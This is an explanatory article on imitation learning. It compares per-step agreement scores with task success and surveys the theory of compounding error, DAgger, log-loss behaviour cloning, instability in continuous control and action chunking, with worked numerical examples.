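# Per-step agreement with human actions as a measure of competence and safety in imitation-trained agents

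## Matching each action and completing the task

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an agent from records of someone else doing the task. The agent might be a robot arm, a driving program, a chess program or a language model. The demonstrator is usually a person, but can also be a program that already does the task well. The usual motive, given by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, is that for many tasks it is easier or safer for an expert to show the behaviour than to program it precisely, write down a reward for it, or let a robot learn it by trial and error.

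Developers often score the resulting agent by how often, or how closely, its actions match what the person did in the same situation, but they usually care about whether the agent can complete the whole task on its own. The matching score is much easier to obtain, so how well it serves as a proxy for task completion matters a great deal.

### Basic terms

An imitation-trained agent learns from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions a person (or other expert) took in them. For a robot arm, a situation is typically a camera image plus the joint positions, and an action is a motor command. In chess, a situation is a position and an action is a move. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action, or assigning a probability to each action, in a given situation.

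*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations. It applies ordinary supervised learning to recorded demonstrations. Developers choose a model (now nearly always a neural network) and a loss that measures how far the model's action is from the demonstrator's, then adjust the model until the loss is small. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also count text generation as imitation, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

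A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task, and a *rollout* is a trajectory that the policy produces by acting on its own. The number of steps in a trajectory is its *horizon*, written $H$. Even a short task can have a long horizon. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) had a low-cost arm pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. At 30 recorded frames a second, an attempt that used the full 30-second limit would have 900 steps.

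### Scoring steps and scoring attempts

*Per-step agreement* means any score that compares the policy's action with the demonstrator's, one step at a time, on recorded situations. Where the actions form a list of options, the plainest version is top-choice accuracy, the share of situations in which the policy's most likely action is the one the person took. For $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, with $x$ for the situation and $a$ for the person's action,

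$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\{\pi(x_h^i) = a_h^i\},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the policy's top choice and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Chess researchers call this *move-matching accuracy*. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, reached 57.1% on a test set of 884,049 positions from online games, against a previous best of 55.9%.

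Top-choice accuracy doesn't account for how confident the policy was, but *log loss* does. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action, and its average over many steps is called cross-entropy. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.5, the loss on that step is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6. *UniMaia* (2026), a paper on human-like chess models, also uses expected accuracy, which is the average probability the policy gave to the human's move.

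These versions can rank policies differently. Suppose that in some chess position, players of a given level choose one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A policy that puts all its probability on the popular move has a top-choice accuracy of 60%, an expected accuracy of 60% and an infinite log loss, because it gives the other move zero probability. A policy that gives the moves 60% and 40% is a better model of those players. It has the same top-choice accuracy and the lowest possible log loss (0.67), but its expected accuracy is only 52%, since $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$.

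Predicted steering angles and joint positions rarely match the recorded ones exactly, so researchers measure the distance between them. They commonly use mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Cowling uses mean absolute error, averaging the gap between predicted and recorded joint values over the recorded frames, the arm's six joints and the steps the arm would carry out before planning again. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) also tried cruder scores, such as whether the predicted steering and the driver's steering fall in the same bin (left, straight or right).

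Outcome scores come from rollouts. The most familiar is task success, the share of attempts in which the agent finishes the task. In games, an *Elo rating* estimates playing strength from results, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. Monroe and colleagues put the human range at roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. For driving, Codevilla and colleagues count kilometres between infractions such as collisions. Theorists prefer total reward, the sum of the numerical rewards the task gives at each step. Foster and colleagues measure an imitator by its *rollout regret*, the expert's expected total reward minus the imitator's.

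None of these measures fully captures how good the agent is, either. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a 90% success rate with retries differs from 90% on the first attempt. In Codevilla and colleagues' simulated town, the distance a model covered towards its goal had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance it drove between infractions (1 would be a perfect correlation).

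*Open-loop evaluation* measures how well a policy matches each human action by scoring its predictions on recorded situations, which its own actions never change. *Closed-loop evaluation* measures whether the policy completes the task by scoring rollouts, in which each action changes the situation it faces next.

### Why developers rely on per-step scores

Researchers use per-step scores mostly because they take so little time and labour to compute. Each of the 930 rollouts in Cowling's study required minutes of a person's attention and a reset by hand. Scoring one saved model on held-out demonstrations (recordings kept out of training) took between about three minutes and an hour on a single graphics processor, without supervision. Behaviour cloning already minimises a per-step loss, so the code for the score exists before evaluation begins.

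Per-step scores are also less noisy than success rates. Cowling's study usually ran ten rollouts per model, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way on the success rate. The held-out error averages over 13,372 frames and is precise to a few percent. Another laboratory with the same recordings can also compute the same figure, whereas Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Critical Interval MSE* that physical trials are hard to standardise across laboratories.

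Testing on recordings is also safer, because a bad prediction can't cause any damage. The ideal test of a driving model would use a fleet of real cars on real roads, but Codevilla and colleagues regard this as out of reach for most researchers. Robots that help around the house without waiting for instructions pose a similar problem. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) describe long studies with real people as costly and risky, and say that earlier researchers used fixed records of human behaviour instead for that reason.

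A simulator would avoid some of these problems. The rules of chess are enough to simulate the game, but for a kitchen or a hospital ward someone has to build a simulator and show that its physics or patients behave enough like real ones. Per-step agreement requires only the recordings. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would do from data gathered while someone else was acting. It measures outcomes without new trials, but the data must cover the choices the new policy would make.

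### A 100-step example

Suppose a task has 100 steps and exactly one of them decides whether it succeeds. On the other 99 there are several equally good actions, and whichever the agent picks, the next situation is the same. (That assumption is artificial. It keeps the recording valid even when the agent departs from it.)

Agent A matches the human on 99 of 100 steps but gets the decisive one wrong, so its agreement is 99% and its success rate is 0%. Agent B matches the human on 60 steps, including the decisive one, and takes different but equally good actions on the other 40, so its agreement is 60% and its success rate is 100%. Anyone choosing between them by agreement would pick A.

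If the scorer gave credit for any good action, not only the recorded one, B would rise to 100% and A would stay at 99%, a gap that is easy to dismiss as noise. Scoring only the decisive step would give A 0% and B 100%, which is the right result, but this requires knowing in advance which step matters. Real tasks are rarely this lopsided, and experiments are needed to find out how often anything like this happens.

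### Four reasons the measures part

**The agent faces situations of its own making.** At each step, an open-loop test puts the policy in the situation the person faced, whereas in a rollout the policy continues from wherever its own actions have led. If a policy departs from the human's action on 1% of steps, independently of each other, the chance that it gets through 100 steps without leaving the human's path is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In the other 63% of attempts, it meets situations that may resemble nothing in the demonstrations, and the 1% figure can't be used to predict how it will behave there. The difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the policy brings about is called *distribution shift*. When small errors lead to situations where further errors are more likely or more serious, the result is *compounding error*, which theorists have tried to bound.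 Other people may also react to what the policy does. Patel and Chernova replaced the fixed human record with a simulated user who adapts to the robot's actions, and some earlier methods then made more work for the user than they saved.

**Steps differ in importance.** A *critical state* is a situation in which only a few actions lead to a good outcome. Huang and colleagues give the example of a gripper moving a bottle, where the grasp is brief and must be precise, but the carry is long and can be done in many ways. Most of the measured error comes from the carry because people carry bottles differently, so the average mainly reflects a part of the task that hardly affects success. When they scored only the critical stretches, across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success went from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher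 success. Codevilla and colleagues found a similar problem in two driving models with similar average steering error. One completed most of its trials, while the other crashed in every one, typically because it got the timing or direction of a turn wrong.

**Several actions may be right.** In Gao and colleagues' example, a robot can pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim. If the recording shows the handle, a good grasp of the rim counts as an error. Distance scores can even rate a bad action above a good one. Say half the demonstrators pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass one metre to the right. A policy that always goes left has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2, while a policy that drives straight into the obstacle has a squared error of only 1.

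*GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its graphical interface, gives an example with three options, which are the recorded action, a valid alternative and an invalid action. The first policy assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the second assigns 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second policy's matching score is twice as high (0.4 versus 0.2), but its chance of acting correctly is lower (0.5 versus 0.9).

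**People are inconsistent.** The same person may act differently in the same situation on two occasions, and different people certainly do. In the 60/40 chess position above, no policy can average more than 60% top-choice accuracy. Missing information explains some of the inconsistency. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, studied the effect of clock time, which most human-like chess models ignore. Players' moves were worse than a chess engine's best move by an average of 0.60 pawns when they had plenty of time left, and by 1.36 pawns when they had under 5% of their time left. In those last moments, a model that received the clock times matched 59.1% of moves, against 56.6% for an otherwise similar model without them. The remaining inconsistency keeps the maximum possible accuracy below 100%, so an accuracy of 57% may be closer to the maximum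 than it sounds. That maximum is hard to measure because most positions after the opening occur only once.

Per-step agreement tends to overstate the competence of an agent that drifts away from the recorded situations or fails at the critical ones, and to understate the competence of an agent that has found other good ways to do the task or imitates people who are hard to predict. All of these can be true of a single agent, and the score alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low overall.

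Per-step error and task success are sometimes related. Within each type of policy that Cowling tested, models with lower held-out error generally succeeded more often, apparently because more demonstrations improved both. The pattern did not hold across types, and the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Per-step error can also mislead when comparing versions of one agent. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary squared error perfectly ranked five versions of a policy that differed only in how long they had trained, but ranked five versions that differed in how much data they had trained on almost exactly backwards.

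## Theory of how per-step error becomes lost reward

For any task, a theorem can give an upper limit on how much reward a policy loses when it acts alone, given only how often it disagrees with the demonstrator on recorded situations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical result of this kind, in which the limit grows with the square of the horizon.

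### The quadratic bound

Write $L$ for the average share of steps on which the policy disagrees with the demonstrator, in situations the demonstrator visited. An agreement of 99% means $L = 0.01$. Write $R$ for the most reward a single attempt can earn, and assume rewards are never negative. The lost reward (the rollout regret) then obeys

$$\text{lost reward} \le R \cdot H \cdot L.$$

The proof is short if the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given situation. We can compare an attempt by the demonstrator with one by the policy, using the same randomness for both so that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The two attempts are then identical until the policy first disagrees with the demonstrator. Along the demonstrator's path, the policy disagrees $HL$ times on average, and the chance of at least one disagreement can't exceed that average. So with probability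 at least $1 - HL$, the two attempts are identical and earn the same reward. Otherwise the policy loses at most $R$, so its expected loss is at most $HLR$, which is the bound.

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound becomes $H^2L$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound in this form. It grows with the square of the task length because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make an error and leaves more reward to lose after one.

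Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, separate two effects of disagreement about actions. They study tasks with no fixed end, where a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count for less and $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon (100 when $\gamma = 0.99$). First, disagreement changes which situations the policy visits, and that shift can be up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average disagreement. Second, reward adds up over the whole attempt, so converting the shift into lost reward introduces another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The final bound has $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ where the bound for tasks with a fixed horizon $H$ has $H^2$.

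### The same agreement with different losses

Take a task with 100 steps worth 1 each, a demonstrator who earns all 100, and a policy that errs on 1% of steps, independently. Suppose any error forfeits the reward of that step and every later one, as when a walking robot falls over and can't get up. The policy collects the reward of step $h$ only if it has made no error so far, so its expected total is

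$$\sum_{h=1}^{100} 0.99^h \approx 63,$$

a loss of 37. Now suppose each error costs only its own step, as when a sorting machine drops one item and carries on. The expected total is 99, a loss of 1. Agreement is 99% in both tasks.

With smaller error rates the quadratic growth is easier to see, because the policy rarely fails early:

| Steps | Agreement | Loss if an error forfeits all later reward | Loss if an error costs one step |
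|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 18.8 | 0.2 |

Doubling the horizon at 99.9% agreement nearly quadruples the loss in the unforgiving task and only doubles it in the forgiving one.

For the 100-step task at 99% agreement, the bound is $100 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 100$, the maximum reward for the task. This is much larger than the loss of 37, but a policy can reach it by getting one decisive step (here the first) wrong every time, like Agent A in the earlier example. The average error rate does not reflect when errors happen, so no bound that uses only $R$, $H$ and $L$ can be tighter.

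Some tasks fall in between. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example from Kääriäinen, in which a model learns to predict each output from the correct previous output but must later use its own predictions. Their formula matches a simple process where one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip reverses it. With a 1% slip rate, the model would get about 29 of 100 outputs wrong.

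### Recoverability and DAgger

The sorting task is more forgiving than the falling task because a single error loses less reward when someone competent takes over immediately afterwards. Let $u$ be the largest such loss. In the sorting task $u$ is 1. In the falling task it can be 100, since even a perfect demonstrator can't rescue an attempt that failed at the first step. Theorists call tasks with a small $u$ *recoverable*.

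Ross and colleagues proved a second bound that uses $u$. It needs a different error rate, $L_\pi$, which is how often the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in the situations that the policy itself brings about:

$$\text{lost reward} \le u \cdot H \cdot L_\pi.$$

The proof uses attempts in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator finishes. The demonstrator takes every action when $t = 0$, and the policy takes every action when $t = H$. Raising $t$ by one gives the policy one more action. If the demonstrator would have chosen the same action, the reward doesn't change; otherwise it falls by at most $u$. Adding up the $H$ changes gives the bound. For the sorting task, the bound is $1 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 1$, which is exactly the loss, but for the falling task it is no better than the old bound.

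Recoverability alone doesn't help behaviour cloning, because ordinary demonstrations give no information about $L_\pi$. Even when recovery is easy, the policy must have learned how to do it. Ross and colleagues saw this in the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, where the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The cloned policy sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle because no demonstration began from that position, although the planner could easily have jumped from there.

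Their remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The new policy then attempts the task, and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the training data, trains a new policy on all the data so far, and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds (roughly $uH$, ignoring logarithms), at least one of the policies loses at most about $uH$ times the error of the best available policy on all the collected situations, plus a constant. For a recoverable task, this bound grows linearly with the horizon.

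The DAgger experiments also included a racing game, *Super Tux Kart*, with a human demonstrator and a track from which the kart could fall. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Adding laps driven by the person alone did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to correct a mistake. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. These were simple linear models, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to modern networks, but extra demonstrations failed to help, as one would expect from the theory.

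DAgger also lets a developer measure how often the policy disagrees with the demonstrator on the policy's own rollouts. In a recoverable task, this rate bounds the lost reward much more tightly than the same rate on recorded demonstrations, but measuring it requires running the policy and having a demonstrator available to label the rollouts.

### Fewer demonstrations than the old theory suggested

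The quadratic bound takes $L$ as given. Someone deciding how many demonstrations to collect needs to know how small $L$ will become or, better, how much reward the trained policy will lose. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises the earlier analyses as giving a loss of order $H^2/n$ from $n$ demonstrations when every step carries reward. At that rate, keeping the loss small on a long task takes many demonstrations.

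In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning with log loss avoids the extra factor of $H$, provided that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

The simplest case shows why. Let $\Pi$ be a finite list of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own, and suppose none of them acts randomly. Training picks a candidate that matches every recorded action. Consider a bad candidate that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in a share $p$ of attempts. It gets through $n$ independent demonstrations without a mismatch with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the chance that any candidate with $p$ above 1.7% gets through is under 5%. So the chosen policy very probably loses at most 1.7% of $R$, whether each attempt has 100 steps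 or 10,000. In general, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{lost reward} \le R \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This formula does not contain $H$. A longer attempt gives the policy more chances to err, but a longer demonstration also gives more chances to expose a flawed candidate during training, and these effects cancel. If every step carries reward, $R$ equals $H$, so the loss grows linearly with $H$ instead of quadratically.

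The condition about shared parameters matters because it affects $\log|\Pi|$. If a policy has separate parameters for each step, $|\Pi|$ is the number of options per step raised to the power $H$. Its logarithm is then proportional to $H$, which reintroduces the factor of $H$.

Neural networks usually assign probabilities to actions, so the counting argument needs a substitute for "matches every recorded action". Log loss supplies one. Adding it up over a demonstration gives

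$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h \mid x_h) = -\log \prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h \mid x_h).$$

The product on the right is the probability that the policy would choose the entire recorded sequence of actions, given the situations that arose. How the environment responds to an action doesn't depend on the policy. Minimising total log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories, taken whole, most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit how far the policy's distribution over trajectories can be from the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues measure this with the squared Hellinger distance,

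$$D^2 = 1 - \sum_{\tau}\sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of trajectory $\tau$ under the demonstrator and the policy. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no trajectory in common. After training on $n$ demonstrations it is at most of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, again with no $H$.

If the demonstrator never acts randomly, the policy leaves the demonstrator's path with probability at most $2D^2$, so the lost reward is at most $2RD^2$.

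### Demonstrators who act randomly

The guarantee is weaker when the demonstrator's actions are partly random. The lost reward is then of order $R\sqrt{D^2}$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a consistent demonstrator.

A one-step task shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the demonstrator picks A or B with equal probability, and A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. A policy that picks A 49% of the time loses 0.01 reward on average. The squared Hellinger distance between the policy and the demonstrator is only 0.00005, but its square root is about 0.007, which is close to the loss. Distinguishing a 49% probability from a 50% one takes thousands of observations with any training method. People are inconsistent in most tasks, so the slower square-root rate is probably the relevant one for human data.

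### Tests of the horizon prediction

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by varying the length of the attempts and comparing policies trained on the same number of demonstrations. They rescaled the rewards so that longer attempts weren't worth more in total. In Walker2d, a simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, the lost reward hardly depended on the length of the attempts. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, longer attempts led to somewhat smaller losses, perhaps because each demonstration then held more examples to learn from.

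In their text task, a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Here the loss did grow with length, and so did a rough measure of the network's complexity, computed from its weights. That is compatible with the theorem, since $\log|\Pi|$ stands for the complexity of the policies under consideration, but it also means that "independent of the horizon" doesn't hold for tasks whose longer versions require a more complicated policy.

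The demonstrators in these experiments were trained networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, ran a similar test with larger language models. They used reinforcement learning to improve a model at arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the improved one. Supervised training on the improved model's answers brought the copy up to the same level. They also tried *on-policy distillation*, a method similar to DAgger in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for what the student wrote. It gave no gain in accuracy or training speed over supervised training. When the answers came from a different and much stronger model, supervised training left the student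 performing well below that model.

Both sets of experiments satisfy the theorem's main condition by design, so they are good evidence that the mathematics describes real networks. They are weaker evidence about people, who may notice things a robot's camera doesn't record or use reasoning that a small model can't reproduce.

### When asking the demonstrator still helps

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, methods like DAgger can't learn from fewer demonstrations than log-loss behaviour cloning needs. This is hard to reconcile with how often such methods do better in practice, and several later papers try to explain the difference.

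One possibility is the way the comparison counts effort. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, point out that a demonstrator can label a single situation instead of a whole attempt. Their variant of DAgger asks for one label per rollout, then updates the policy at once. For a consistent demonstrator, its loss after $N$ labels is of order $uH\log|\Pi|/N$. If one label takes $C$ times as much effort as one step of an ordinary recording, the interactive method has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$. With a total reward $R$ of 1,000 and at most $u = 10$ lost to a single error, a label could take dozens of times the effort of a recorded step and the guarantee would still be better. In four simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps, the method matched or beat behaviour cloning on several with half as many labelled steps, though its advantage was smaller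 on the easier tasks.

Demonstrators also make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that noise replaces a good demonstrator's action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and ask what a learner needs to match the demonstrator without the noise. If it learns from recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed for an $H$-step task can grow like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With 1% noise, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. This is roughly because a recording shows correct behaviour late in a task only if nothing went wrong earlier, and almost no long recording is free of errors. If the learner can instead ask the noisy demonstrator about situations it reaches by itself, the requirement grows only as a power of $H$.

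Researchers had a small language model add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate results. With a clean teacher, behaviour cloning learned fastest. The researchers then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with probability 0.2, and corrupted everything after the first error. Behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million queries, but a version of distillation designed for noise reached perfect accuracy. This kind of noise is extreme, and the theory for it mostly assumes that the learner knows the noise rate or that the good demonstrator never acts randomly.

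Noise in the demonstrations also affects how an agreement score should be interpreted. In the earlier 100-step task, one error forfeits everything after it. If the demonstrator errs on 1% of steps, an agent that never errs would disagree with the recording on about 1% of the steps before a failure, but it would still earn the full 100 because those disagreements are the demonstrator's errors. An agent that agrees with a perfect demonstrator on 99% of steps could earn 63, because the disagreements are its own errors.

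Interaction can also help a learner that is too small to copy the demonstrator's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a learner may still be able to represent how much reward each action leads to, and that it can use this if it can query the demonstrator in the states it reaches itself.

### From training guarantees to observed scores

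Foster and colleagues' result concerns how many demonstrations are enough. It applies to the policy that training selects, before anyone has scored it, and depends on the policy class and the amount of data. If a developer instead measures 99% agreement on held-out recordings for a policy that is already trained, the bound for that policy is still $R \cdot H \cdot L$. Even with log-loss training, the same 99% agreement can correspond to a reward loss of 1, 37 or 100.

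The old bound can still guarantee a small loss if agreement is high enough. For a demonstrator who never acts randomly, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of $R$ requires $HL \le 0.01$, which means 99.99% agreement for 100 steps and 99.999% for 1,000. Lower agreement isn't evidence of failure, because the bound only limits how large the loss can be. Agent B in the earlier example had 60% agreement and lost no reward. Gao and colleagues accordingly advise looking for the causes of imitation failures in factors such as data coverage and distribution shift, rather than in supervised learning itself.

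Held-out log loss is somewhat more informative than accuracy when the demonstrator is consistent. If the loss averages $\ell$ per step, the policy stays on the demonstrator's path for a whole attempt of $H$ steps with probability at least $e^{-H\ell}$. Over 100 steps, this lower bound is about 99% for an average loss of 0.0001 and about 37% for an average loss of 0.01.

With human demonstrators, the log loss has a floor above zero, and that floor is usually unknown. A perfect model of the players in the earlier 60/40 chess position has a log loss of 0.67. Over 40 such positions this adds up to about 27, so the formula above guarantees almost nothing, even though the model loses no reward relative to the players. The distance between trajectories depends on how far the log loss is above its floor. Two policies scored on the same recordings share that floor, so comparing their log losses shows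 which is closer to the demonstrator on those recordings, but not how far either is from a perfect model. The guarantees for log loss can also fail if no policy in the class can match the demonstrator or if actions are continuous. In some continuous tasks, errors grow exponentially with the horizon.

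## Theory for continuous control and imperfect models

The log-loss guarantee assumes that a policy can learn to choose exactly the demonstrator's action. That is realistic when actions come from a list, but not when they are quantities such as steering angles or motor commands. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sees $n$ points on a smooth curve and must predict its height elsewhere. The typical error shrinks like $1/n$, but in the worst case no prediction is ever exactly right, however large $n$ is. Such a learner disagrees with the demonstrator on 100% of steps, which makes the quadratic bound useless. A guarantee for continuous actions has to use the size of the errors and account for their effect on later steps.

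### Errors that grow or shrink

The same per-step error can lead to very different outcomes, depending on whether deviations from the demonstrator's path grow or shrink. Suppose a policy puts a robot 0.001 units off the path. If the deviation grows by 10% per step, it reaches about 14 units after 100 steps, since $0.001 \times 1.1^{100} \approx 13.8$. If it shrinks by 10% per step, it falls below a ten-millionth of a unit, and even a policy that adds a new error of 0.001 at every step would never be more than 0.01 units off.

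Control theorists call a system *stable* when the effect of a disturbance dies away, so that after $t$ steps it is at most $C\rho^t$ times its original size, for some constant $C$ and some $\rho$ below 1. A system is stable on its own if deviations shrink even when the actions are fixed in advance, and stable under a particular policy if they shrink when that policy reacts to them.

One might expect a system that is stable on its own and also under the demonstrator to be easy to imitate. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it need not be. They constructed a family of tasks with both properties, smooth physics and a smooth demonstrator who never acts randomly. With enough data, a learner can make its error on the demonstrator's path, $\epsilon$, as small as it likes. But for any learning method that produces a "simple" policy, there is a task in the family where the loss in rollouts is at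 least of order

$$1.05^H \cdot \epsilon,$$

up to a cap. The multiplier is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A simple policy has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the situation, and any randomness in it is the same everywhere. The result covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning.

### How an accurate learner can make a system unstable

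The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In the simplest version, the state has two coordinates, and the first is zero throughout the demonstrations. Both systems are stable on their own, but system 1 is stable only because its coordinates are linked. Without the link, its first coordinate would grow.

The demonstrator's action cancels the effect of the second coordinate on the first, and a learner that copies the demonstrator accurately cancels it too. The learner's own reaction to errors in the first coordinate must then keep the system stable. Say the error is $x$ and the learner responds with an action of $ax$. With the settings that Simchowitz and colleagues used in their experiments, the error at the next step is

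$$(1.125 + a)\,x \ \text{ in system 1,} \qquad (a - 0.969)\,x \ \text{ in system 2.}$$

System 1 is stable only if $a$ lies between −2.125 and −0.125, and system 2 only if $a$ lies between −0.031 and 1.969, so no value works for both. Each system's demonstrator would use a value that cancels the error in a single step, but the recordings contain no such error, so the learner can't determine which value it needs. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems, but it wouldn't match the demonstrator. A learner given the physics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the real system stable.

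Simchowitz and colleagues turned a four-dimensional version into a benchmark and trained an ordinary neural network on 8,192 demonstrations. During training, held-out error fell while the deviation in 32-step rollouts rose. Random actions produced larger errors at first, but those errors didn't build up, so random actions eventually did better than the learned policies. The task was designed to be hard, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary tasks behave this way.

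The worst case is even more severe for systems that are not stable on their own. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed such tasks in which the multiplier is $2^H$ for every method that learns only from the demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it produces.

### Richer policies

For systems that are stable on their own, the lower bound applies only to simple policies. More complex policies can avoid the underlying problem, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the next deviation is either $1.1x + u$ or $-1.1x + u$, where $u$ is the action and the sign is unknown. Any fixed, smooth reaction fails for one of the signs, but a policy that alternates between $u = 1.1x$ and $u = -1.1x$ works for both. If the first action is wrong, it turns a deviation of 0.001 into 0.0022, and the next action cancels it.

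Choosing between the two actions by coin flip also works most of the time. The chance of choosing wrongly ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000, though the deviation would by then have grown to about 2.7. A policy with memory could instead infer the sign from the result of its previous action.

Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can represent this kind of situation-dependent randomness, and they did better than the ordinary network on the benchmark. Researchers usually justify them by the need to imitate people who do a task in several ways, but this demonstrator did the task in only one way. Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence on richer policies preliminary.

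### Action chunking

*Action chunking* means predicting several actions from one observation and carrying them out before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that it prevents error from growing exponentially if the system is stable on its own, the chunks are long enough, and the policy would be stable in some model of the system, even an inaccurate one. The error in a rollout is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrator's path, however long the rollout is.

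Chunking helps because the policy can't amplify a deviation while it isn't reacting to it. Suppose the policy triples its deviation each time it observes the state, and the deviation then shrinks by 10% per step until the next observation. Chunks of 11 steps are enough for the deviation to shrink overall, since $3 \times 0.9^{11} \approx 0.94$. If the policy multiplied the deviation by nine instead, 21 steps would be enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification.

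Zhang and colleagues trained policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions on the benchmark system. All had a training error of at most one millionth, but the deviation grew exponentially when the policy received a new observation at every step, and chunking greatly reduced it. In Tool Hang, a simulated robot task that requires precise insertion, executing longer chunks improved success more than predicting them did. Success fell again with very long chunks, because a robot executing 32 actions at 20 per second goes 1.6 seconds without using new observations.

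Chunking often works well for robot arms because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards them. The arm and controller together form a stable system for the policy to control. The simulated runner HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking severely degraded its performance.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested that assumption directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added an error of typical size to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged and tracked the deviation. Over 24 steps, the deviation grew fast enough to at least double in 3% to 31% of states, depending on the task and the source of the states, and shrank fast enough to at least halve in no more than 5.5%. Over the first 8 steps, it grew fast enough to double in 40% to 85% of states. Deviations usually rose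 quickly and then levelled off, so the 10% examples above are too simple in both directions. Letting the policy react at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

Since strong shrinkage is rare in these tasks, stability probably isn't the whole reason chunking works. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared it with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These are the success rates on a suite of 90 simulated tasks (Libero-90) and three harder ones:

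| Task | One action, latest observation | Action chunks | One action, older observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

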